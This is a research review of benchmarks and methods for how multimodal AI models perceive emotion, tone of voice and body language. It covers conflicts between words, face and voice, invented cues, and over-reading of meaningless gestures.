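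Sounds inside speech are harder to handle because a system has to both detect them and get the words right. *The NVVSpeech Challenge 2026* reviews ten systems for Chinese and English and covers 16 kinds of vocal sound. The systems still had difficulty recognising breaths and gasps, and they faced a trade-off between detecting the sounds and transcribing the words accurately. A sigh like the one in Ben's video message is closer to these quiet sounds than to a sneeze.

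### Replying to a speaker's mood

Recognising a mood is useful in conversation only if the reply takes it into account. *EmoS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces EmoSBench, a test built from about 4,000 synthetic spoken dialogues. The model grades a reply to a speaker from 1 (unusable) to 4 (excellent), and its answer counts only if it matches the official grade exactly. The human scores are averages for six graduate students.

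| What the grading depends on | Guessing | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | GPT-4o-Audio (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit emotion and vocal cues in one turn | 29.0% | 86.0% | 48.8% | 40.0% |
| The cause of an emotion, mentioned earlier | 26.5% | 85.5% | 71.5% | 76.3% |
| A voice that contradicts the speaker's stated plan | 24.5% | 82.0% | 45.8% | 34.0% |
| All ten tasks | 26.4% | 86.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |

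People found the three tasks about equally hard. The models came closest to human scores when the evidence was in the words of earlier turns, and did far worse when it was in the voice. EmoS, a version of Qwen2.5-Omni that Wang and colleagues trained on similar dialogues, averaged 83.8%. On 531 examples from real conversations on YouTube, its score fell to 62.9%, Gemini's to 43.3% and GPT-4o-Audio's to 36.0%. Synthetic speech therefore makes all three models seem more capable than they are. The researchers report no human score for the real conversations.

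Other developers work on how the reply sounds. *Speech LLMs That Breathe* (2026) trains two speech models to add sighs, laughter and murmurs of agreement to their answers where a person would, and reports that the answers sound more natural. However, a well-placed sigh is not evidence that a model has recognised the user's mood.

Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested what live voice systems do when a speaker's tone should change a decision. They gave OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and two versions of Qwen3.5 Omni three roles: an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who is crying but insists that nothing is wrong, a bank officer confirming an $8,400 transfer with a customer who sounds frightened, and a recruiter signing up a volunteer whose agreement is plainly sarcastic. The voices were synthetic, but five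 listeners identified the distress, fear or sarcasm every time.

Each of the four systems played each role five times. They ended every call with the crying caller, enrolled every sarcastic volunteer, and approved the frightened customer's transfer in 19 of 20 runs. Yet when asked directly how the speaker sounded in the opening clips, every system except Qwen3.5 Omni Flash reliably detected the emotion. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus was right in all 20 attempts on each emotional clip and never reported the emotion in the calm or sincere versions. A text model given only the words found no distress or fear and reported sarcasm in 5 of 20 attempts, so the systems must have used the voice.

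This matches what Peng and Nuchged found inside smaller models, where information about tone was present but had too little influence on the answer. In the live systems, part of the problem may be that the role included no instruction to consider the voice. Bartelds and colleagues added an instruction to pay attention to how the caller sounded and not to act on the words alone if the voice suggested distress, coercion or insincerity. With it, Gemini referred the frightened customer's transfer to other staff in all five runs, GPT Realtime 2 and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus in four, and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash in two. All four systems still approved most of the calm customers' transfers. With the instruction, the systems also mentioned the crying caller's distress more often, but they ended the call in 19 of 20 runs.

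## When face, voice and words disagree

In a video clip, a woman says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, with her jaw tight and her brows drawn together. Most people would doubt her. Researchers call this a cue conflict, because her words suggest one feeling and her face and voice suggest another. If a multimodal model is given the whole clip and asked how she feels, researchers can tell from its answer which cues it relied on. Clips in which all the cues agree are much less informative, because a model can answer correctly from the words alone.

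### How attention weighs the sources

By the time the language model starts work, the picture, the sound and the words are all tokens in one sequence. The model combines them through attention. To work out the next word of its answer, it gives each earlier token a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The model then blends the information from the earlier tokens in proportion to these weights. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and a model has dozens of layers. The scores depend on training, and nothing in the procedure itself favours a face over a sentence or the reverse.

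Suppose the woman's clip becomes 3 word tokens, 12 sound tokens and 140 picture tokens, 4 of which cover her face. If every word token scores 4, every sound token 2 and every picture token 0, the words get about 42% of the weight, the sound 23% and the picture 36%. The four face tokens share only 1%, and the rest of the picture's weight goes to her clothes and the wall behind her. If the model had learned to score the face tokens at 4 as well, they would get 36% and the words 27%.

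### Clips with misleading words

In *Words Speak Louder?* (November 2026), Wang, Xiao and colleagues examined this kind of fusion in a small language model they had trained to rate how positive or negative a speaker is. The words, voice and face enter the model as three separate blocks of tokens. Placeholder tokens fill the block of any missing source, so the researchers could give the same model all or part of a clip and compare the answers.

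The researchers used four public collections of clips, two English and two Chinese, and selected the clips in which the words suggest the wrong answer while the face or voice suggests the right one. For the Chinese clips, they used existing human ratings of the words, face and voice separately. For the English clips, they used models trained on only one of these sources. The table gives ranges across the four collections.

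| Input | Sources agree | Words mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Face, voice and words | 90–98% | 17–59% |
| Face and voice | – | 63–87% |
| Face only | – | 55–84% |

The model could evidently read many of the faces and voices, but the transcript made its answers worse. Replacing the language model with others of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters did not help, though that range is too narrow to predict how a much larger model would behave.

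To test general models, Wang, Xiao and colleagues assembled 620 clips with misleading words, such as sarcasm and polite refusals, and 280 in which the words match the speaker's sentiment but an expression or gesture misleads. In one clip with misleading words, a child happily reports that grandpa is about to tell the father off. Eight open models from 2024 and 2025 classified the speaker's sentiment as positive or negative. They scored 5.5–32.7% on the clips with misleading words, where guessing would get 50%, and 89.6–99.3% on the others.

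The low scores exaggerate the problem. The researchers kept a clip with misleading words only if most of a panel of four text-only language models misread its transcript, so any model that interprets text as the panel does will fail. One text-only model got 5.5% of these clips right, so a program that reversed its answers would score 94.4% without any picture or sound. On the other 280 clips, the reversed answers would score 0.7%. It is better to compare one model's accuracy with different inputs. Three models given the clips without sound lost 46 to 53 percentage points when they also received the transcript. This is strong evidence of text bias, the tendency to follow the words when other evidence contradicts them, but only for clips that the researchers chose because the transcript misleads.

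### From layer to layer

Wang, Xiao and colleagues also traced where in their own model the words come to dominate. They recorded the internal state $h$ at each layer $\ell$ with all three sources, with the words alone and with no content at all. The prompt makes these states look nearly identical, so the researchers subtracted the no-content state before comparing the other two:

$$\rho_\ell=\cos\left(h^{\text{all}}_\ell-h^{\text{none}}_\ell,\; h^{\text{words}}_\ell-h^{\text{none}}_\ell\right)$$

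The closer $\rho$ is to 1, the more the state for the full clip resembles the state for the words alone. It averaged 0.49–0.63 over the first two-thirds of the layers and 0.68–0.81 over the last third, while similarity to the face-only state fell. Without the words, the late state mostly resembled the voice-only state. On one English collection, its similarity was 0.93 to the voice-only state and 0.38 to the face-only state. In the woman's clip, the middle layers would thus hold a mixture, and the last layers would turn it into something close to the state for the words "I'm fine" alone.

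The model's internal state is also a weak sign of conflict. Wang, Xiao and colleagues measured how far the full state differs from the words-only state. In three of the four collections, the difference was larger for a randomly chosen conflicting clip than for a randomly chosen agreeing one only 53–60% of the time, against 50% by chance. Comparing the model's face-only and words-only answers worked much better. On one Chinese collection, they disagreed on 73% of the conflicting clips and 27% of the agreeing ones.

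Similar internal states do not prove that the words caused the answer. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) provides causal evidence from two audio models, Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, but for conflicts between spoken and written words, such as a recording that mentions closed stations and a text that mentions open ones. When the researchers disabled the components that matter most for processing the text, the share of answers that followed the recording rose from 33–44% to 67–85% in Qwen2-Audio and from 18–37% to 81–95% in Ultravox, depending on the type of sentence. The models had therefore retained the content of the recording, but the text components had suppressed it.

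### Models that lean on the voice

*Benchmarking and Bridging Emotion Conflicts for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, August 2025) found a different bias. The researchers built a test called CA-MER from 1,500 film and television clips. In 500 clips only the face shows the true emotion, in 500 only the voice does, and in 500 both do. The models described the emotion in their own words, and the researchers compared the emotion words with the clips' official labels.

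| Model | Face is right | Voice is right | Both are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-LLaMA (fine-tuned on emotion) | 47.7% | 59.9% | 59.2% |
| VITA-1.5 (general) | 49.4% | 57.5% | 57.2% |
| SALMONN (no video input) | 29.4% | 53.4% | 47.7% |
| Chat-UniVi (no sound input) | 43.4% | 42.3% | 50.4% |

Emotion-LLaMA scored 12 points lower when it had to rely on the face. Han and colleagues examined its attention in clips where the face showed the correct emotion but the model answered wrongly, and found that the middle layers gave the sound more weight than the picture. The sound token received a weight above 0.15, while no picture token received more than about 0.001.

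The researchers trace this bias toward the voice to the number of tokens. Emotion-LLaMA represents the picture with 256 tokens and the sound with just one. To test this explanation, they retrained the model with copies of the sound token, which add no information. As they added copies, accuracy rose on clips where the face was right and fell on clips where the voice was right. With 256 copies, the model favored the face instead.

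The attention formula alone would predict the opposite, since more tokens with the same score attract more total weight. The effect presumably comes from the retraining. Han and colleagues suggest that information spread over many picture tokens is sparse and noisy, so a model learns to prefer a compact summary, and copying the sound token removes that advantage.

CA-MER does not fully separate the voice from the words. The audio includes the spoken words, and the models also received subtitles, so some of their bias towards the voice may be bias towards the text. Emotion-LLaMA also helped to produce the labels, although three people checked all of them.

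Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that surplus picture tokens do harm. In *EmoMM*, a test with 4,000 English and Chinese clips, they used software to remove everything in the picture except the person, which left roughly as many picture tokens as sound tokens. Adding the video lowered accuracy before this change but raised it afterwards.

### How general is text bias?

Sun and colleagues also measured how much each source contributes to a model's accuracy. If $A$ is the accuracy with a given set of sources, the contribution of the face $F$, given voice $V$ and words $W$, is its average gain over every order in which the sources could arrive:

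$$\phi_F=\tfrac13\left[A(F)-A(\varnothing)\right]+\tfrac16\left[A(FV)-A(V)\right]+\tfrac16\left[A(FW)-A(W)\right]+\tfrac13\left[A(FVW)-A(VW)\right]$$

When the sources agreed, the video supplied 33.3% of the total, an equal share, but its share fell to 20.8% when they conflicted. The models were most likely to be right when the words pointed to the right answer, less likely when the voice did, and least likely when the video did.

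Accuracy nevertheless fell only slightly. With five labels to choose from, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 52.1% on agreeing clips and 46.5% on conflicting ones, and Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scored 59.9% and 56.2%. Wang, Xiao and colleagues saw a far steeper fall because they defined conflict differently. In their conflicting clips the words are always wrong, so a model that follows them always fails, whereas in EmoMM any of the sources may mislead. People's ratings of the words alone also agreed with the rating of the whole clip better than ratings of any other single source did, so a model trained on such clips is usually right to follow the words.

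Models rely less on words when the subject is not a speaker's feelings. In *Beyond Text-Dominance*, Yan, Cao and colleagues (2026) combined a picture, a sound and a sentence about three unrelated things, such as an animal, a vehicle and a musical instrument, and asked ten models what the example was mainly about. Eight chose the picture more than half the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) chose it in 72% of cases and the sentence in 7%. No model chose the sound more than 21% of the time. A sentence such as "the bird is squawking" has no special authority on what the example is about, whereas "I'm fine" comes from the person whose feelings are in question.

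The form of the evidence also matters. A photograph of a dog is direct evidence of a dog, but a picture of the sentence "this is a dog" is only a statement. *Tri-PvP* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated the two in 8,000 three-way conflicts about animals, emotions, environments and music. The picture was either a photograph or a written statement, the sound was either a recording or a spoken statement, and the text was always a statement. The picture was the most common choice in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and condition. But when the sound was a spoken statement, Qwen2.5-Omni followed photographs in 49.7% of cases and written statements in 12.7%. Sound showed the opposite pattern. When the picture was a photograph, Gemma 4 followed recordings in 0.9% of cases and spoken statements in 25.4%.

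Piao and colleagues attribute this to the encoders, since picture encoders learn from photographs and many audio encoders learn to transcribe speech. The woman's flat tone would then be at a double disadvantage, because models use audio least and, within audio, use tone least.

The amount of information in each source and the order of the sources also affect which one a model favours. *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) reports strong text dominance after swapping whole channels between examples, but its texts were narrative passages, and the paper attributes part of the effect to their richness. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models a written passage and a contradictory picture of a different passage. When the researchers reversed the order, 8 of the 13 models switched which source they favoured on one set of questions, and 6 did on another.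 Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the picture in both orders, and the older LLaVA models favoured the text. In Tri-PvP, a source generally influenced Qwen2.5-Omni more when it came last, just before the question. Jing and Laban found that even models of equal accuracy can differ with identical transcripts.

The claim that models follow the text therefore holds for general models that judge a speaker's sentiment from a clip with a transcript, but not for models that identify objects and scenes, where the picture usually dominates. In the woman's clip, nearly everything favours the words. She states her feelings outright, and only her flat voice and a small part of the picture contradict her. A general model will probably accept that she is fine, while an emotion-tuned model like Emotion-LLaMA might rely on her voice. These predictions are based on older models, since none of the conflict tests on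 speakers' emotions includes the strongest models of late 2026.

### Invented cues

A model can also remove a conflict by reporting evidence that does not exist. If asked why the woman is upset, it might mention tears or a trembling voice that are not in the clip. *Distorted or Fabricated?* (2026), a survey of errors in video models, describes cases in which a model calls a neutral face excited because the voice is upbeat. Models also often describe sounds that the picture suggests but the recording does not contain. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026) tries to correct this with training on preference pairs.

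Such errors are likely because a language model bases each word on the words before it as well as on the clip. Once a model has written that a woman is anxious, it may add that her voice trembles, because descriptions of anxious people often mention a trembling voice. *DSPO* (2026) similarly argues that models make up visual details to fit an emotional conclusion, because emotional cues are subtler than objects and harder to extract.

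*EmotionHallucer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures this problem with paired questions. For a clip of a woman speaking in a flat voice, a pair might ask "Is her voice flat?" and "Is her voice trembling?" A model gets credit only if it answers yes to the first and no to the second, so guessing scores 25%. The 2,742 questions cover text, images, sound and video, and some test facts from a psychology textbook.

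| Model | True statement accepted | False statement rejected | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 69.4% | 68.2% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 70.3% | 67.6% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) | 52.8% | 63.5% | 18.7% |
| Emotion-LLaMA (2024) | 72.9% | 33.5% | 15.4% |

The individual scores imply that Qwen2.5-Omni got exactly one question right in 79% of the pairs. This happens when a model gives the same answer to both questions, so it was barely distinguishing the true statement from the false one. Emotion-LLaMA accepted two-thirds of the false statements. On the perception questions alone, without the textbook facts, the scores were lower still, at 33.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10.5% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 9.7% for Emotion-LLaMA.

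A yes-or-no question introduces the false cue, though, and a model might never have mentioned it unprompted. A follow-up, *Multi-Faceted Evaluation and Mitigation of Emotion Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, September 2026), therefore had 19 models describe 532 clips freely. One language model split each description into separate claims, and others checked each claim against the clip. The table shows the percentage of unsupported claims.

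| Model | Facial expression | Body movement | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 6.4% | 10.8% | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0% | 15.8% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4o (ten frames, no sound) | 23.8% | 18.7% | – |
| Emotion-LLaMA | 40.7% | 77.9% | 40.0% |
| AffectGPT | 37.7% | 55.6% | 53.0% |
| R1-Omni | 25.4% | 59.2% | 67.6% |

The last three models, all specialised in emotion, described far more cues that weren't in the clips than the general models did. Fine-tuning on emotional descriptions may train a model to mention a face, a gesture and a tone even when the clip shows nothing notable. AffectGPT described a trembling voice and slow, cautious speech in a clip where the speaker was calm. R1-Omni described a woman as having raised eyebrows, wide eyes and an aggressive tone and labelled her angry, but she was looking down and the right answer was "sad". Size made little difference. Qwen3-VL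 had an overall rate of 15.3% with 8 billion parameters and 14.9% with 30 billion.

Invented descriptions of the voice are the most common error in the general models that process sound, which fits their weak use of sound in the conflict tests. The rates are approximate because one of the checking models, Qwen2.5-Omni, was also being tested and has trouble with tone itself. Still, on 100 samples, the automatic scores correlated well with those of three experts (0.84). The measure also ignores omissions, so a model that never mentions the voice is counted as making no errors about it.

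Zeng and colleagues found that invented cues early in a description tend to lead to errors in the reasoning and conclusion that follow. Unsupported claims also more often contained pairs of emotion words that commonly occur together, which fits the explanation that these errors come from language habits.

### Remedies inside the model

Since attention decides how much each source counts, several groups have tried to adjust it directly. Han and colleagues' system, MoSEAR, does so while the model is running. It looks for layers that give more total weight to the sound than to the picture, and within them for heads that lean towards the sound more than the layer as a whole. If such a head gives weights $S_A$ to the sound and $S_V$ to the picture, and the layer's ratio of sound to picture is $c$, the system moves the amount

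$$\Delta=\frac{S_A-c\,S_V}{1+c}$$

from sound to picture. A head with 0.6 on the sound and 0.1 on the picture, in a layer with a ratio of 2, would transfer 0.13. That leaves 0.47 and 0.23, the same ratio as the layer.

MoSEAR also adds experts, small trainable modules beside the frozen language model. One processes picture tokens, one processes sound and text tokens, and one processes all tokens. For each clip, another small network sets the relative weights of the first two, keeping each between 40% and 60% so that neither can dominate. The table gives the average of accuracy and recall on CA-MER.

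| Version | Face is right | Voice is right | Both are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion-LLaMA | 49.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| More weight on all picture tokens | 52.1 | 54.0 | 60.6 |
| Selected heads adjusted | 52.3 | 56.1 | 62.1 |
| Separate experts | 53.9 | 59.6 | 66.6 |
| Separate experts and selected heads (MoSEAR) | 56.4 | 60.3 | 66.8 |

Giving the picture more weight everywhere helps when the face is right but hurts when the voice is right. Adjusting only the biased heads avoids this trade-off, but the experts contribute more, and separating them by source may not be the main reason. On another emotion test, Emotion-LLaMA scored 51.5, experts of similar size that all processed every source scored 56.8, and experts separated by source scored 59.4, so about two-thirds of the gain came without separation.

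CHASE, a method by Sun and colleagues, trains a small network to estimate from the model's internal signals whether the sources conflict and which to trust. If a conflict seems likely, CHASE shifts attention in four heads per layer. Accuracy on conflicting clips rose from 46.5% to 51.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni and from 47.8% to 53.0% for VITA-1.5. Both remained below Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 56.2% without adjustment. Shifting attention without the trained network slightly lowered Qwen's score. CHASE and MoSEAR both need access to a model's internals, so users of commercial models cannot apply them.

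Two other methods try to make models rely more on sound, the source they use least. Cho, Yoo and colleagues copied late-layer information about the sound back into earlier layers, which raised the share of answers that followed the recording from 35% to 46%, where 50% would be an even balance. Piao and colleagues compared Gemma 4's next-word predictions with and without the picture and text, and shifted the output towards the predictions made from sound alone. When both picture and sound contained statements, the share of answers that followed the picture fell from 74.9% to 38.8%, and the share that pointed out the conflict or reported all three sources rose from 7.2% to 38.6%. The model did not follow the sound much more often, and it followed the text slightly more.

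Wang, Xiao and colleagues first tried letting the face-only and voice-only answers override the combined one whenever they clearly contradicted the words. On one Chinese collection, this raised accuracy on conflicting clips from 58.6% to 72.3% but lowered it on agreeing clips from 93.7% to 86.8%, because the face-only and voice-only answers were often wrong. They then trained the model to answer well from each source alone, and stopped correcting its combined answer on clips where those answers disagreed. On the other Chinese collection, this raised accuracy on conflicting clips from 38.7% to 47.7%. On the 620 clips with misleading words, accuracy rose only from 58.8% to 61.7%, slightly below the 61.9% that always answering "negative" would score.

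Xing and colleagues tried to reduce invented cues through prompting alone. The model first lists what it can observe and what it knows about emotion, then answers, explains its answer and answers again. On the perception questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 33.4% to 37.8% and Qwen2.5-Omni from 10.5% to 20.2%. Emotion-LLaMA rose from 9.7% to 26.0%, about the level of random guessing. Gemini became better at rejecting false statements but worse at accepting true ones, so part of its gain came from rejecting statements more often.

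Zeng and colleagues' system checks each sentence as the model generates it. If a claim lacks support, the system lowers the probability of the words that express it and rewrites the sentence, up to three times. The model then continues from the best version. The overall rate of unsupported claims fell from 32.4% to 23.5% for AffectGPT and from 16.1% to 12.8% for Qwen2.5-Omni. But the same automatic checker guided the corrections and scored the results, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the output to the checker. Each answer took about 157 seconds, which is too slow for a conversation.

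## Inferring a state of mind from a cue in context

In the meeting from the first section, Ben and Anna both fold their arms, Ben over his lost project and Anna because she is cold. A model that notices the folded arms still has to work out from the situation what they mean in each case, if anything. Most tests of this step also supply the conversation, and a model can often answer from the conversation alone.

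### Three abilities, tested separately

Motion2Mind (November 2025), the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, tests Knowledge, Detection and Explanation separately. Its 1,022 items cover 222 kinds of cue and 397 states of mind. Each item is a four-second clip from a sitcom, film or reality show. Software proposed the cues. People then checked that each cue was visible and relevant, and used a body-language dictionary to choose the meaning that fitted the scene. This answer key is debatable, for reasons given in the next section.

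The Knowledge test has no video. Some questions name a cue, such as crossed arms, and ask which of four meanings is most plausible. Others give the meaning and ask for the cue. The larger language models did at least as well as four experts trained in psychology, though the experts may have been hampered by not having the context they normally work with. The questions are fairly easy, because the researchers chose wrong options that were far in meaning from every correct one. In a true-or-false version, even a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters judged 88% of the pairs of cue and meaning correctly.

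For Detection, models received the frames of a clip and either chose the cue from four options or classified a named cue as present or absent. For Explanation, they received the clip, up to a minute of the script and the name of the cue, and chose the state of mind behind it. In another task, they chose the next line of dialogue. The table gives accuracy, and its two middle columns split the Explanation items into cues with a meaning and cues without one.

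| | Cue, four options | Cue, yes or no | Meaningful cues | Meaningless cues | Next line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 89.0% | 76.3% | 86.3% | 90.0% |
| Non-experts | – | 92.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| o1 (2024) | 64.3% | 45.0% | 64.9% | 50.6% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 64.3% | 45.4% | 64.9% | 49.4% | 67.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (2025) | 65.0% | 69.3% | 65.5% | 30.0% | 83.2% |
| InternVL3-8B (2025) | 68.0% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 29.5% | 81.5% |
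| InternVL3-2B (2025) | 67.0% | 95.6% | 51.3% | 6.5% | 68.9% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

InternVL3-2B, the smallest model in the table, beat the experts on the yes-or-no questions with a score of 95.6%. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a habit of answering "appears". But a model that always says yes gets only 50% on a balanced test, so the habit can explain the score only if the named cue appeared in nearly every item. The low scores also suggest this. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, got 32.3%, which is unlikely from guessing on a balanced test but easy to get if most of the cues are present and the model tends to say no.

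The column therefore mostly measures how readily a model answers yes. If so, o1 answered no for more than half of the cues that were present, including a woman touching her neck. The human scores have the same weakness, since they don't show how often people would report a cue that was absent. In the four-option version, a tendency to answer yes doesn't help, and InternVL3-2B scored about the same as InternVL3-8B and o1. Lee and colleagues give no human score for that version, so Motion2Mind shows that models miss many cues but not how much more often than people do.

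On Explanation as a whole, experts scored 81.3% and o1 scored 62.5%, but these two averages cover different mixtures of items. The experts' figure is the plain average of their scores on meaningful and meaningless cues. For o1, the share $m$ of meaningful cues follows from its own scores:

$$64.9\,m+50.6\,(1-m)=62.5\quad\Rightarrow\quad m\approx 0.83$$

With the same mixture, the experts would have scored about 78% and the non-experts about 65%. The gap between o1 and the experts would then shrink from 19 points to about 15, and o1 would be nearly level with the non-experts. But the people judged only 50 items, so differences of a few points mean little.

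### Cues that mean nothing in particular

People often lean forward, scratch or shift in their chairs for reasons unrelated to their state of mind. In the Motion2Mind items built around such movements, the cue is easy to see, but the annotators found no meaning for it in the scene, and the correct answer is that it has none. In one clip, someone simply sits forward, and o1 interpreted this as an intention to show empathy.

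Both groups of people scored about ten points higher on meaningless cues than on meaningful ones, while all the models in the table scored lower. Qwen2.5-32B was right on 65.5% of the meaningful cues and 30.0% of the meaningless ones. Qwen2.5-3B got none of the meaningless cues right, although random guessing would have got a quarter of them. Models seldom made the opposite mistake of calling a meaningful cue meaningless.

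This matters more in practice than one would expect from the overall scores. If a user asked Qwen2.5-32B about 100 movements, half of them meaningless, then at the rates above it would explain about 33 of the 50 meaningful ones correctly and invent a meaning for 35 of the others. Fewer than half of the meanings it reported would be right, compared with at least two-thirds for the experts.

Over-reading differs from the invented cues of the previous section because the movement is real and the model makes up only its meaning. Models probably learn to over-read from text. Books on body language explain what each gesture reveals, and people rarely write about gestures that meant nothing. The wording of the question may also contribute, since asking why Anna has folded her arms implies that there is a reason worth knowing.

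Prompting Qwen2.5-32B to take the character's perspective before answering raised its score on meaningless cues from 30% to 40% and left its score on meaningful ones unchanged. But it lowered the model's score for choosing the next line from 83.2% to 67.0%. The other prompting methods that Lee and colleagues tried on this model made it worse at explaining cues.

### What the dialogue gives away

The o1 model was better than the experts at choosing the next line of dialogue, with 95.7% accuracy against their 90.0%. Language models are trained to predict text, and the script supplies most of the evidence. The script also helps with explaining cues. When Lee and colleagues cut the number of frames from 32 to as few as four, accuracy fell less on Explanation than on Detection.

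The best evidence of how well models can do from words alone comes from MMLA, a collection of 61,016 short utterances with video. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) assembled it for *Can Large Language Models Help Multimodal Language Analysis?* from nine existing datasets, mostly of television series, films, talks and online videos. Models label the speaker's intent and emotion, the type of utterance (such as a question), whether the attitude is positive or negative, whether the speaker is joking or sarcastic, and how clients and therapists behave in counselling sessions. Some models received only the transcript, and the others also received the video.

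Several of these multimodal models contain the same language model, Qwen2-7B, which makes them easier to compare. The table shows average accuracy across all the test sets, before and after fine-tuning on labelled examples.

| Model (2024) | Input | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Words | 48.5% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Words and video | 47.1% | 67.6% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | Words and video | 43.3% | 67.5% |
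| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Words and video | 40.7% | 67.5% |

Without fine-tuning, all three models did worse with video than their underlying language models did with the words alone. After fine-tuning, the models with video did better by about 1.4 points. Using larger models made little difference. GPT-4o, the best model before fine-tuning, scored 52.6%, compared with 50.3% for the best text-only model, InternLM2.5-7B. After fine-tuning, the best multimodal model scored 69.2% and the best text-only model 66.2%.

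Most of what the models learned from fine-tuning had nothing to do with faces or gestures. A text-only Qwen2 with half a billion parameters rose from 22.1% to 62.8%, presumably by learning how each dataset uses its labels. Video helped only slightly, possibly because these models are bad at using it rather than because it contains little evidence. Tone of voice probably played no part, since the models worked from text and video.

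A model can often tell from the words alone whether a speaker is asking a question, making a request or expressing a positive opinion, and what they are likely to say next. It needs the recording to identify which movement someone made, or to tell whether a woman who says she is fine looks fine. To judge whether a cue means anything, it needs both. The script can show that Ben has a reason to be upset, but the model also needs to see that he folded his arms when the manager made the announcement, and not an hour earlier, when the heating failed.

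### From perceiving to responding

Motion2Mind tests one cue at a time. *HumanSense* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is broader. Its 3,882 questions cover 15 tasks, which range from recognising a gesture or an expression, through judging the relationship between two people, to choosing a suitable response. People answered 450 of these questions, 30 from each task. The table shows some results on this sample, including the average over the 13 tasks that use video.

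| Task | People | GPT-4o (2024) | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a hand gesture | 76.7% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Naming a facial expression | 93.3% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| Relationship between two people | 83.3% | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| Whether a conversation is harmonious | 96.7% | 46.7% | 76.7% |
| Whether someone is lying | 53.3% | 30.0% | 56.7% |
| Expression that a listener should show | 86.7% | 66.7% | 70.0% |
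| Next reply in a counselling conversation (sound only) | 93.3% | – | 36.7% |
| Average of 13 video tasks | 87.5% | 55.2% | 57.8% |

Qwen2.5-Omni had the highest average of the models on this sample, almost 30 points below people. With only 30 questions per task, individual scores are imprecise: InternVL3-8B scored 66.7% on lie detection in the sample and 55.5% on the full set. People did no better than chance at detecting lies, so that task is a poor measure of how well a model reads people. GPT-4o's 23.3% on facial expressions resembles its result on FERBench and may again reflect how the model was given the pictures. It also received no sound.

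Sound helped Qwen2.5-Omni most when it judged relationships and harmony. Adding a transcript as well helped little more. This may be because the model already gets the words from the recording, so it is unclear whether tone of voice contributed anything.

A right answer can also rest on a bad reading. Qin and colleagues trained a version of the model to reason, and they print several examples of its reasoning that they consider successful. In one, the model correctly identifies two men as father and son, partly because their faces are similar. It also cites the younger man's white shirt, on the grounds that people often associate such shirts with casual or family clothing. A score based only on the final answer gives this response full credit.

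### Newer models

Tests from 2026 cover stronger models but seldom include people for comparison. *E3mo-Bench*, by Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026), has one part on the emotions that people in a video express and another on the emotions that a video evokes in its viewers. Only the first part concerns nonverbal cues. It has about 2,600 questions on single videos and 2,400 that ask the model to compare two. Gao and colleagues collected the clips from existing datasets of films and television, and used face detection to help choose them.

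| Model | One video | Two videos | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B (2026) | 69.5% | 54.7% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 70.4% | 52.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B (2025) | 67.5% | 54.8% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) | 67.3% | 47.4% | 57.8% |
| AffectGPT (2025, trained on emotion) | 44.7% | 34.8% | 40.0% |
| Guessing | 40.2% | 40.0% | 40.1% |

The models were far better at describing one person than at saying how two people differ. A comparison requires judging degree, and a model that recognises two faces as sad may have no basis for saying which is sadder. Qwen3-Omni, the only model in the table from the group that also processed sound, did no better than the best models working from video alone. But the researchers favoured clips with a visible face, which gave visual information an advantage over sound. GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage, because it drafted labels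 that human annotators then checked.

Models also rated how pleasant, how intense and how much in control a person seemed. Qwen3-Omni's ratings had rank correlations with human ones of 0.77, 0.65 and 0.53. The 15 annotators were most consistent about pleasantness (0.89, where 1 is perfect) and least about control (0.56), so part of the difficulty comes from the task itself. An earlier test, MME-Emotion (2025), is similar in size (6,500 questions, according to Gao and colleagues), but it uses 33 fixed categories instead of rating scales.

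How close models have come to people depends on the test. Gemini 3.6 Flash (July 2026) was level with people on PsycheMME, where a much smaller model got 64% from the question alone. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen2-VL-72B, after training on the tasks in MMLA, got 86.3% on one set of lines from television series, compared with 85.5% for people. In both tests, much of the information needed to answer is in the words. On cues that mean nothing, o1 was 23 points behind people with no training in psychology, but o1 is a 2024 model, so the gap may well be smaller today.

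### Knowing when to speak

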